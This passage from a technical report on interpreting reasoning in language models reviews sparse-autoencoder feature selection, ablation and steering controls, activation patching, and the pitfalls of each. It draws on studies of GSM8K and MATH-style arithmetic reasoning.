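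The experiment can't show that there is no representation of reasoning. Dataset and reasoning type matched exactly, so removing all trace of one was bound to remove the other. The experiment does show that the original 100% was not evidence of such a representation.

### Necessity and sufficiency

An ablation needs a control, because removing almost anything from a network does some harm. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a good control on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. In one task, the prompt paired arbitrary trigger words with arbitrary labels, and the model had to find the triggers among distractors and give the right label. The researchers picked nine features that were active in nearly every example and zeroed them just before the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4% on examples the model had got right before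 the ablation.

They then zeroed 20 other sets of nine features, matched to the selected nine for how often and how strongly they fired, and accuracy averaged 93.6%. The selected features therefore matter far more than similarly active ones, although zeroing the random sets still lowered accuracy by about six points. The researchers also added back the part of each activation that the autoencoder could not reconstruct. Without this step, these errors could have caused some of the drop.

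Even this result does not establish what the features do. Hoang and colleagues note that some of their selected features may reflect input structure, formatting or output type. Lenient marking removes part of this ambiguity for a maths model, because a model that omits only the answer marker keeps its lenient score.

Tests of sufficiency also need a control, because randomly chosen features can partly recover a model's answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a test of features that are active both when a model predicts an answer and when it writes a chain of thought. Keeping only those features largely recovered the model's answer. Random sets of the same size, drawn from the features active during prediction, had an average recovery of 0.45, about 0.60 below that of the selected features.

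Failing a steering test is weak evidence against a feature. When Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts, the effect on the next-token scores rarely had a consistent direction, especially for features involved in copying or following a rule given in the prompt. That makes sense because a feature that helps to copy a number should favour 36 in one problem and 15 in another. Adding a fixed amount of the feature everywhere doesn't supply the number to copy.

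Patching can test both properties, depending on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it noising when the experimenter puts corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests necessity. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests sufficiency. They use logic gates to explain why the results can disagree, and the pencil problem has room for both kinds:

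- **AND:** a component needs both the 3 and the 12 to produce 36. Corrupting either number breaks the result, but if both are corrupted, restoring one fixes nothing.
- **OR:** the model can take 36 from either of two internal copies. Restoring one copy is enough, but corrupting one does nothing while the other remains.

Noising alone would therefore miss the two copies of 36, and denoising alone would miss the two inputs to the multiplication.

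### How much of the gain a feature carries

Necessity and sufficiency concern a model's ability, while mediation concerns the improvement from training. Two fractions measure it, each calculated separately for strict and lenient accuracy:

```
share removed by ablation
  = (fine-tuned − fine-tuned with features ablated) / (fine-tuned − base)

share restored by steering
  = (base with features added − base) / (fine-tuned − base)
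```

The share restored by steering is the gap recovered. The following figures are invented:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned | 58% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned, set A ablated | 25% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned, set B ablated | 50% | 51% |

Training added 38 points of strict accuracy and 10 points of lenient accuracy. Ablating set A removes 33 of the strict points and 1 of the lenient points, so A accounts for 87% of the strict gain and 10% of the lenient gain. Ablating set B removes 8 strict points and 9 lenient points, so B accounts for 21% of the strict gain and 90% of the lenient gain. If adding A to the base model gave 54% strict and 51% lenient accuracy, that would restore 89% of the strict gain and 10% of the lenient gain.

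In this example, ablating B doesn't affect format. Dividing strict by lenient accuracy gives the proportion of correct answers that are in the required format: 40% for the base model, 97% after training, 42% without A and 98% without B. The 21% arises because ablating B makes more answers wrong, and wrong answers fail strict marking whatever their format. Strict marking requires both a correct answer and the right format, which is also why the strict shares of A and B add up to more than 100%.

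A small lenient gain also makes the shares imprecise. An accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and about 3.5 points on a sample of 200, which is a third of the lenient gain in this example. Comparing the models problem by problem helps, but a share such as 90% still needs a confidence interval.

A more serious problem is that ablation also removes what the base model could already do. Suppose set C does the multiplication in both models, and ablating it cuts the fine-tuned model's lenient accuracy from 60% to 10%. The formula gives 500%. C is clearly necessary, but we can't tell from this result whether training improved it.

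A better test sets the features in the fine-tuned model to the strengths they had in the base model, instead of to zero. The reverse test puts the fine-tuned model's strengths into the base model. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a general version of this reverse test, called cross-model activation patching, in which both models process the same input. Because the two models would soon write different solutions, the experimenter has to run both on the same text at every token. The experimenter also has to use the same feature dictionary for both models.

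Cross-model patching finds where a change takes effect, which may not be where training made it. For example, a late feature can restore the gain just by passing on something that changed ten layers earlier. *Weight Patching* therefore combines cross-model patching with a method that transfers parameters between the models.

### Testing for membership of a circuit

A feature that computes or carries a result should pass a more specific test. In the pencil problem, the model writes 36 and then 28 when each pack holds 12 pencils, and 30 and then 22 when each pack holds 10. The experimenter copies the candidate features from the position of the written "30" to the position of the written "36", leaving the text unchanged. If those features carry the intermediate result, the model should now finish with 22.

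A feature for line breaks or answer boxes has no obvious way to produce 22. General damage might stop the model from writing 28, but it would rarely make the model write 22. Repeating the test over many problems gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports values of around 85% in earlier work on a simple reasoning task. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the model may still get 36 from the unchanged token or recalculate it from the problem.

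The swap shows that a feature carries a number, but not which components supply or use it. For that, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat the features of several autoencoders as parts of the network and search for the connections between them. Each feature at each token position becomes a node. So does each autoencoder's error, the part of the activation that its features fail to rebuild. The importance of a node a is its indirect effect:

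```
IE(a) = m(clean run, with a set to its value in the other run) − m(clean run)
```

Here m is a number computed from the model's output. For the first step of the pencil problem, it could be the log-probability of 30 minus that of 36. A large effect means changing this one node moves the model towards 30. Computing the effect exactly would take a separate run for every node, so Marks and colleagues estimate it from gradients, much as EAP-IG does for edges. They keep nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold, then do the same for edges. They check the circuit's faithfulness and its completeness. To measure completeness, they ablate the circuit and see whether the rest of the model can still do the task.

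"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested its circuit-finding method on whether Pythia-70M, a very small model, chose verbs that agreed with their subjects. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 ordinary neurons were needed to explain half. The comparison favours the features because the nodes include error nodes, and a single one can contain a great deal of activity that the features don't explain. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream badly disrupted the model.

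One circuit handled sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like…", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural. Others detected the clause boundary and helped move that information to the end of the clause, where further features favoured the right verb form. The boundary features look like punctuation detectors, yet the computation depends on them, much as the iteration head depends on its end-of-input marker. Tracing connections could show whether the computation in maths solutions depends on features for step breaks in a similar way.

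The same method would be harder to apply to larger, maths-trained models because it needs autoencoders for every layer, and Marks and colleagues name training them as the main obstacle to scaling up. The autoencoders also need to be accurate. In Pythia-70M, their errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. If they left much more than that unexplained, the circuit could run largely through error nodes, which have no interpretation.

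### Separating format from reasoning

In maths training data, correct steps and the trained layout nearly always appear together. Marks and colleagues deliberately created an equally severe overlap by training a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. After inspecting the 67 features in the classifier's circuit, they ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set with all four combinations of gender and profession, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

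Human judgement about features can therefore separate two signals that the training data never separated. But only the balanced set could show that it had worked. The equivalent for maths would cross layout with reasoning:

| | Trained layout | Plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct steps** | `3*12 = <<3*12=36>>36, 36-8 = <<36-8=28>>28 #### 28` | Three packs of twelve make 36 pencils, and giving away 8 leaves 28. |
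| **Wrong or empty steps** | `3+12 = <<3+12=15>>15, 15-8 = <<15-8=7>>7 #### 7` | The teacher likes pencils and is happy to share them. |

A format feature should be active in both cells on the left, while a feature that tracks correct reasoning should be active in both cells at the top. A feature that is active only at the top left responds to the combination of format and correct reasoning. Ablating the feature in each condition would be even more informative. If ablation has an effect only when the model uses the trained layout, the feature probably isn't doing arithmetic that the model needs in every format.

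Getting a model to produce these four kinds of text is difficult. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) compared three instructions on the first 250 GSM8K test questions. The study used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked positions across a whole reply instead of writing from left to right.

| Instruction | Replies with reasoning | Median length (tokens) |
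|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 0% | 4 |
| Finish with "The answer is X" | 96.4% | 277 |
| Think step by step, then finish the same way | 100% | 284 |

The instruction about the answer's format did not mention reasoning, but the model still reasoned in 96.4% of its replies. A researcher who used this instruction as the "format only" condition would therefore be comparing two sets of worked solutions. Forbidding reasoning removes it but leaves almost no text in which to look for layout. Models that write from left to right may respond differently, although training on worked solutions gives them a similar tendency to reason.

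Replies in plain prose are also scarce. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports that, with minimal instructions, an instruction-tuned model used labels such as "Step 1:" and "Step 2:" in 64.5% of its GSM8K replies. Only 8.9% were a single block of text. These single-block replies may come from unusual problems, so comparing them with the rest could also pick up differences between the problems.

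Imposing a layout may also change the reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) finds that structured output does the most harm when the model has to produce it while reasoning, particularly on problems near the limit of its ability. *The Format Tax* (2026) avoids this by having the model answer in ordinary language, then reformat its answer in a second turn, which gives the same solution in two layouts. However, the model copies results into the reformatted version, so a feature that computed 36 in the first turn may not be needed in the second.

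When the written steps are wrong, the model may still do the correct calculation. If the experimenter writes "3*12 = 35", the model may compute 36 when it reaches the equals sign, before it reads the 35. A feature that does multiplication would then fire in the "wrong steps" condition as well. Choosing the wrong operation, as in the table, makes this less likely, but the model could still work out the right answer. Empty steps carry the same risk, and if they are shorter, they also reduce the amount of computation. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* recommends varying such factors one at a time and stating in advance which result would count against the preferred explanation.

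### How interventions mislead

When an experimenter ablates an important attention head in some networks, a normally inactive backup head may compensate for much of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 0.7 of it, so a head that adds 1.0 to the correct token's score would appear to add only 0.3. Ablating a feature may underestimate its importance in the same way, so a small drop in accuracy does not prove that the feature is unused. Ablating likely backups at the same time, or also testing sufficiency, can reveal the missing effect.

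General damage causes the opposite error. It lowers accuracy regardless of what the ablated part does, as the trivia heads in Park and colleagues' experiment showed. It can also look like a successful patch. Suppose a patch is meant to make the model score 30 above 36, and the experimenter measures the difference between the two scores. The unpatched model scores 36 much higher, so anything that makes its scores more even will shrink the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's score separately. If the score for 36 has fallen but the score for 30 has not risen, the patch has probably only done damage.

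Accuracy can miss a feature that makes the right answer more likely without making it the top choice, and can exaggerate the importance of a feature whose small effect happens to change the top choice. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that, in models with up to 6 billion parameters, different measures and ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretations.

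A patch can also succeed without using the model's normal route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x:

```
hidden values:  h = (x, 0, x)
output:         y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x
```

The network carries x to the output through h₃. Changing h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ is always 0, although changing it would affect the output. Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output by using the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, and leaves h₃ unchanged, so it only appears to have found where the network stores x.

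Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a shop and John then hands something over. It had to name Mary as the recipient. The researchers looked for the information about which name came first. The figures below show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

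| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

The MLP direction seems important even though patching the whole layer does not help. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output also eliminates most of the direction's effect. The residual-stream direction passes both checks.

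Wu and colleagues object to calling this an illusion. They show that even h₃, the route the toy network really uses, fails the test, because the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5 after its disconnected part is removed. They also note that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that a consistent partial shift still matters, since several components may need to act together to change an answer.

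When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too found the information in the residual stream and hardly any in the MLP layer. They recommend learning a direction from many examples and testing it on new ones. Comparing the direction with a patch of the whole component is another useful check. Steering a maths model carries a related risk, because strong steering can push activations outside their normal range and trigger a pathway that the model doesn't use when it solves problems.

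The features also depend on the dictionary. Autoencoder training starts from random values, so feature 500 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 500 in another. Du and colleagues avoid mismatched numbering by using one dictionary for the model before, during and after training. But retraining the autoencoder could divide the same activity differently, perhaps splitting one feature for operators into separate features for plus and minus signs. A claim about a set of features is stronger if the researcher trains a second dictionary, selects features by the same rule and finds that they account for a similar share of the gain.

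A dictionary with randomly chosen directions is another useful control. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and others in which autoencoders with frozen random components did about as well as fully trained ones at editing a model's behaviour and detecting concepts. If random directions reproduce a maths result, that result is poor evidence that the trained dictionary has found the model's own units of computation.

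## How reasoning features are selected, and why many fail closer tests

An autoencoder for a mid-sized model often has 16,000 or 65,000 features, too many to patch or ablate one by one, so researchers studying reasoning start with a shortlist. They usually pick features that are more active around reasoning than elsewhere, but greater activity is the weakest of the five kinds of evidence listed in the previous section. The rest of the study, including any steering or ablation, depends on which features are on the shortlist.

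### Contrasting two sets of texts

Contrastive selection compares reasoning texts with ordinary ones. Ma and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, followed the procedure of earlier studies in order to test it. Their reasoning texts came from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard maths problems with long worked solutions, or from a general question-and-answer dataset with written-out reasoning. The ordinary texts came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. The procedure has four steps:

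1. Take 1,000 texts from each side and cut them to 64 tokens.
2. Run the model on every text and record each feature's highest activation at any token.
3. Compare the two sets of maxima for each feature, using Cohen's d.
4. Drop features whose difference is small or could easily be chance, rank the rest by d and keep the top 100.

Cohen's d measures the gap between two averages in units of the spread within each group:

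```
d = (mean maximum in reasoning texts − mean maximum in ordinary texts) / pooled standard deviation
```

If a feature's maximum averages 9 in reasoning texts and 5 in ordinary ones, with a pooled standard deviation of 5, then d is 0.8. By convention that is a large effect, but the two sets of maximums still overlap a lot. If both followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen reasoning text would have a higher maximum than a randomly chosen ordinary one only about 71% of the time. The top 100 features in the main experiments had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04.

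When the maximum is used, a feature that fires once on "Wait" and is silent for the other 63 tokens gets the same score as one that fires just as strongly throughout. Features that detect particular words can therefore easily score highly. The two sets of texts also differ in topic, notation and tone, not only in reasoning.

The shortlists depend heavily on the dataset. In two Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for maths and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32, depending on the layer. A feature for general reasoning should appear on both lists, though one specific to mathematical reasoning could appear only on the maths list.

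### Searching by reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from vocabulary instead. They studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using an autoencoder with 65,536 features at layer 19. They listed the words that appeared much more often in DeepSeek-R1's solutions than in reference solutions to the same problems. After removing words very common in books, they chose ten that seemed to signal uncertainty, reflection or exploration.

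They then gave every feature a ReasonScore:

```
ReasonScore = (share of activity near the ten words) · H^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)
```

Each share is the feature's average activation divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. H measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds equally to all. A feature that responds equally to two of the words and ignores the rest has an H of log 2 / log 10, or 0.30, so its first term shrinks to 43% of its value. H therefore penalises features that detect a single word, but a feature that detects hesitant language in general would score very well.

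Galichin and colleagues inspected the top 200 features by hand and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The passages that most strongly activate their four example features are full of "but", "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". It's hard to tell from these passages whether a feature represents doubt or only the words used to express it, because the selection rule guaranteed that those words would be nearby.

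It is also unclear how much of the model's activity the dictionary misses. Galichin and colleagues reported in their 2025 preprint that it explains 68.5% of the variance, but they gave 84.2% in the version published in 2026, with the same steering results.

For the steering experiments, they added each of the 46 features to the residual stream at twice its maximum activation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point. Another 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and the other eight lowered it by up to four. They then tested the best nine, and one that shortened the model's answers, on two more benchmarks, taking the majority answer of four attempts. Some of the results are below.

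| Feature added | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Average tokens, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 3,900 |
| 4395 ("reflection") | 56.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 4,700 |
| 61104 ("uncertainty") | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 3,600 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | 3,400 |

The largest gain, on AIME, is four problems out of 30. The 2.2-point gain on MATH-500 is 11 problems out of 500, and it probably overstates the effect, because Galichin and colleagues picked the features for doing well on those same problems. Six of the seven features in their table improved all three scores, which is more persuasive. However, they compared the steered model with the unsteered model, not with a model that had random directions of the same size added.

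Even if the gains are real, Ma and colleagues point out that a feature which only detects "wait" could produce them. Steering it makes the model write "wait" more often, and the word may prompt a check that the model could already do. They cite earlier work in which simple changes to the generated text raised scores on the same kinds of benchmark. The feature would then be a switch, much like the one that starts chain of thought, and not part of the computation. This explanation fits feature 16778, which lengthened the answers most, but fits feature 61104 less well, since it made the answers slightly shorter.

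### Three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues set three conditions, all of which a feature must meet:

- It is reliably active in text that involves reasoning and much less active in other text (reasoning specificity).
- It stays quiet in non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider" (non-spurious correlation).
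- It responds in the same way when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style without changing the logic (semantic invariance).

Contrastive selection checks only the first condition. To check the second, Ma and colleagues inserted typical words into unrelated text. To check the third, they had another language model write counterexamples. They also give a mathematical reason to expect many candidates to fail.

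### Why a sparse dictionary favours cues

Their argument splits the model's activation during reasoning into two parts:

```
h = a·v₁ + b·g
```

The direction v₁ represents a cue that accompanies nearly all reasoning, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, and is spread randomly and evenly over n other directions. The expected energy (squared length) of g is 1, so b sets the scale of the varied part.

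The autoencoder gets a perfect dictionary W, with one feature for each of these directions, all at right angles to one another. It chooses the strengths z that minimise

```
‖h − W·z‖² + λ·(sum of the absolute values in z)
```

Because the directions are at right angles, we can work out each strength separately. If the activation has size x along one direction, the best strength z minimises (x − z)² + λz. Setting the slope to zero gives z = x − λ/2. The sparsity penalty therefore subtracts λ/2 from each strength, or sets it to 0 if x is smaller than λ/2.

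The cue comes out with strength a − λ/2, however large n is. The varied part has the same total energy whatever the value of n, but it divides that energy among n directions, so each has a typical size of only b/√n. As n grows, more and more of them fall below the threshold. Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving fraction of the varied part's energy is, on average, at most

```
√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u,     where u = λ·√n / (2b)
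```

Take a penalty-to-scale ratio λ/b of 0.5, which puts the threshold at 0.25b:

| Varied directions (n) | Typical size of each | u | Upper bound on surviving energy | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25b | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.10b | 2.5 | 1.4% | 0.24% |

A typical component equals the threshold at 16 dimensions, but at 100 dimensions a component must be two and a half times the typical size to reach it. A cue as strong as the whole varied part (a = b) keeps 75% of its strength in both cases.

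Ma and colleagues prove a similar but weaker result for Top-K autoencoders. If 32 features can be active at once, as in the autoencoder that Du and colleagues trained, the bound on the surviving share is above 100%, and so rules nothing out, until there are roughly 500 varied directions.

The theorem assumes that the cue is stable and the reasoning is not. If the language model had a stable direction for "this step is a subtraction", the same mathematics would preserve it. A real autoencoder also learns its dictionary, so it could give a common combination of directions its own feature. Ma and colleagues use their theoretical model to motivate their experiments, not to describe how autoencoders train. Still, the assumption is plausible for the numbers in a solution, which may be 36 in one problem and 15 in the next. A search for what all reasoning texts share would tend to miss them.

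### Inserting the trigger words

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these tokens into 500 web texts and compared the feature's maximum activations with those in 500 unaltered web texts. In the simplest versions, they put three tokens at the start of a 64-token text, scattered them through it, or replaced random words with them. Other versions used two- or three-token sequences, or tokens together with the words that usually came before them.

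They tried eight versions and classified each feature by the version with the largest effect. They called a feature token-driven if that version's d was at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it was 0.5 to 0.8, weakly token-driven if it was 0.2 to 0.5, and context-dependent if it was below 0.2.

The main experiments covered 14 configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, 45–90% of the top 100 features responded at least weakly to the inserted tokens. Eight more configurations, with three other models and two other ranking measures, widened the range to 43–96%.

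| Model and layer (maths texts) | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 58 | 13 | 19 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Distilled Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

The third row uses the autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues trained. But Ma and colleagues chose the features by Cohen's d, so they did not directly test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues selected.

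The headline range includes small effects. Counting only large effects lowers the share to between 23% and 66% in the main experiments, and in the two Gemma 2 models it is below 10%. With 500 texts in each group, even a d of 0.2 would rarely arise by chance, so the weak responses are probably real, but a weak response to a word doesn't mean that the word explains the feature.

Figures for Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 support the same caution. Inserting the tokens into web text raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 in reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, only about a third of the way to the 144 in reasoning text. A few very active features probably account for most of the change in the mean.

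### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues next looked at the context-dependent features, taking up to 20 from each configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, a feature's top tokens and some of the reasoning texts in which it was most active. Gemini proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects and then wrote two kinds of text to test it:

- non-reasoning text that fits the hypothesis, which counted as a false positive if the feature reached more than half of its maximum in the reasoning texts;
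- paraphrases of the reasoning texts, which counted as false negatives if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind. It then judged whether the feature was genuine. It classified none of the 248 features from the main experiments as genuine, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also rejected all 117 features from the three other models.

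Three examples from Gemma-3-4B give an idea of what it found:

- **Feature 1123** fired on a solution about a girl who has 7 stickers and gives 4 away. It also fired on a description of stocking a break room with coffee, written in the first person with adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". It did not fire on an impersonal explanation of the sticker problem.
- **Feature 13118** fired on a way of working out 63 × 400 by multiplying by 4 and then by 100. Gemini concluded that it responds to language about handling things separately, because it also fired on instructions for packing china and for curling hair.
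- **Feature 163** fired on plans for answering a question. It also fired on directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple, which had the same pattern of "To…", "first" and "must".

These are good reasons to doubt the label "reasoning feature", but they are less clear evidence that the features have nothing to do with reasoning. Dividing a packing job into ordered parts is a kind of planning, which some people would call a form of reasoning. The rewritten sticker solution mentions subtracting the stickers Jane gave away but never states that 3 remain, so it describes the method without finishing the calculation.

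### Steering the top candidates

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with the three layer-22 features with the highest d on the maths texts. Like Galichin and colleagues, they added each feature at twice its maximum activation.

| Feature added | GPQA Diamond (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 | 26.7 |
| 578 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| 0 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| 1053 | 13.6 | 20.0 |

In a plain-language summary for the conference, Ma and colleagues write that changing such features has little effect on benchmark performance, but this is true only of feature 578. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and two of the steered models scored lower. The most likely explanation is that steering damaged the models generally and often stopped them from giving a usable answer. Such damage doesn't show whether the features belong to reasoning.

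The results do not contradict those of Galichin and colleagues, who used a different model and reported the features that had helped most in a first trial. Ma and colleagues took the top three features by d without checking whether they helped. They treat steering as a supplementary test, not as a reliable sign that a feature encodes reasoning.

### How far the negative result reaches

Ma and colleagues' strict definition excludes any feature that responds both to a cue and to the reasoning that usually accompanies it, though they accept that such mixed features may exist. It would also exclude known parts of circuits, even though they contribute to the computation. For example, the iteration head depends on a marker at the end of the input, and a component that detects this marker would fail the definition because it would fire in any text that contained one. A neuron for "result between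 150 and 180" would fail because it is inactive during most reasoning.

The selection method matters more for this report's question than the details of the tests. Contrastive selection is meant to find features that are active in every kind of reasoning, but a chain-of-thought circuit is likely to contain many parts that are active only for certain numbers, operations or positions. Those parts may not have ranked in the top 100. The failure of all 248 features is therefore strong evidence against this way of choosing candidates, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the dictionary. Ma and colleagues say that reasoning may be spread over many features, or stored in a form that no single feature captures.

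The choice of texts may also have led to worse candidate features. Sixty-four tokens is about enough for the pencil solution, but not for a long trace in which the model tries one approach, finds a mistake and goes back. Web text is an imprecise comparison for maths because almost any feature that responds to mathematical content will distinguish the two. A better shortlist might come from contrasting full solutions with direct answers to the same problems, which would remove the difference in topic, or correct solutions with incorrect ones in the same style, which would remove most of the difference in wording.

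The reliance on Gemini is a more serious weakness. The activations are measurements, such as feature 1123 firing on a text about coffee. But Ma and colleagues used Gemini to judge what counted as non-reasoning text and whether a paraphrase had preserved the logic, and to give the final verdict. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample. The paper does not report a positive control, such as running the same procedure on a feature already known to track meaning, so we can't tell how often the procedure would reject a good feature.

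Even so, a high d doesn't establish that a feature responds to reasoning. A researcher still has to rule out that it responds to particular words, and inserting a few tokens had at least some effect on most of the candidates here.

### Larger units: steps

One response is that single tokens are the wrong unit. A step of reasoning may take 20 tokens, so a dictionary that describes each token separately will learn a lot about words. Researchers have used sentence-level autoencoders to build steering vectors, and two designs from 2026 also work with longer stretches of text.

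*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced an autoencoder that represents a whole step with one sparse list of numbers. Its encoder is a small language model that reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step. Its decoder is another language model, which has to reconstruct the current step from the sparse list, the problem and the earlier steps. The list therefore only needs to contain what is new in the current step. For the second line of the pencil solution, it has to convey that the 8 pencils are subtracted from the total, but it doesn't need to store the 36, because the decoder can read that in the first line.

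Yang and colleagues built one version from Qwen2.5-0.5B and another from Llama-3.2-1B. They then trained a small classifier to predict from the sparse list whether a GSM8K step was correct.

| Input to the classifier | Correctness, GSM8K (%) | Correctness, MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commoner label) | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| Token-level features, combined over the step | 74.4 | 86.9 |
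| Step-level features, Qwen version | 78.6 | 82.7 |
| Step-level features, Llama version | 80.6 | 86.2 |

The step-level features do better on GSM8K, but the token-level ones are slightly ahead on MATH-500. Yang and colleagues infer that language models have some awareness of whether a step is correct before they write it. The experiment does not support that, because the encoder computes the features from the finished step.

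To check that the list leaves out the background, they encoded a step in one problem and decoded it in another. Three language models rated how independent the result was from the original problem, and their average scores were all above 4.9 out of 5. In two case studies, changing the entries that different solutions shared altered the wording, while swapping the entries unique to each solution altered the order of operations or the approach. This is the kind of separation between wording and reasoning that matters for this report, but two examples are weak evidence.

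Yang and colleagues report neither a token-injection test nor a paraphrase test, and there are signs that their features would do poorly on both. The decoder has to reproduce each step word for word, so the features must encode its phrasing as well as its logic. For instance, they predict the length of a step to within about two tokens. An automatic tool that matches features to patterns in the text could also predict when the Qwen version's features would fire on GSM8K, with precision and recall of about 80%. Since wording predicts these features so well, inserting the right words may well activate them.

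A more basic problem for anyone looking for circuits is that Yang and colleagues trained the encoder as a new network, starting from the original model's parameters. Its features describe the steps, but they are not directions in the activations of the model that wrote those steps.

### Larger units: chunks

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) trains autoencoders on the original model's activations, averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The activations come from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs the chunk's average. Cross-Chunk is trained to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk, which should favour content that carries over from one passage to the next, and Joint-Chunk does both. A language model judged that 34.8% of randomly chosen Mean-Chunk features represented a stable concept, compared with 17.2% for a standard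 token-level autoencoder.

They also ran the closest thing yet to a repeat of Ma and colleagues' tests. For each dictionary, they chose one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, and fixed a threshold above which the feature counted as active. They then tested it on new passages and on two rewritten versions of each:

- a cue-free version, which kept the reasoning but removed the telltale words;
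- a cue-only version, which kept some of those words but removed the reasoning.

The Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking detected 66% of the passages without cue words such as "wait", while the corresponding features in two token-level dictionaries detected less than 5%. A single feature can therefore detect a change of plan without such a cue, at least when the activations are averaged over a longer passage.

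The feature only partly passes the paraphrasing test, since it still missed a third of the passages. The overall results are also more modest than the backtracking figure. Wang and colleagues average the detection rate on cue-free passages and the rejection rate on cue-only ones, so a feature that never fired would score 50%. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59% and 64%, while the token-level dictionaries scored 47% and 26%.

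The cue-only passages are an easier test than token injection. Ma and colleagues tested each feature with its own strongest triggers. Wang and colleagues built their passages from words that triggered the token-level features, then used the same passages to test the chunk-level features. Averaging also protects a chunk-level feature from isolated words, because three inserted tokens make up only about 2% of a 128-token chunk. A fair equivalent would insert the phrases, topics or writing styles that most strongly activate the chunk-level feature into text without reasoning. No one searched for counterexamples tailored to the chunk-level features either. Neither design has therefore passed the full set of tests, although chunk-level features have done better than token-level ones on the part that Wang and colleagues tried.

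A language model wrote the passages, which were ordinary prose of about 280 to 420 words rather than maths solutions. A feature that activates on a change of plan in such a passage may not help the model change its own plan when a calculation goes wrong.

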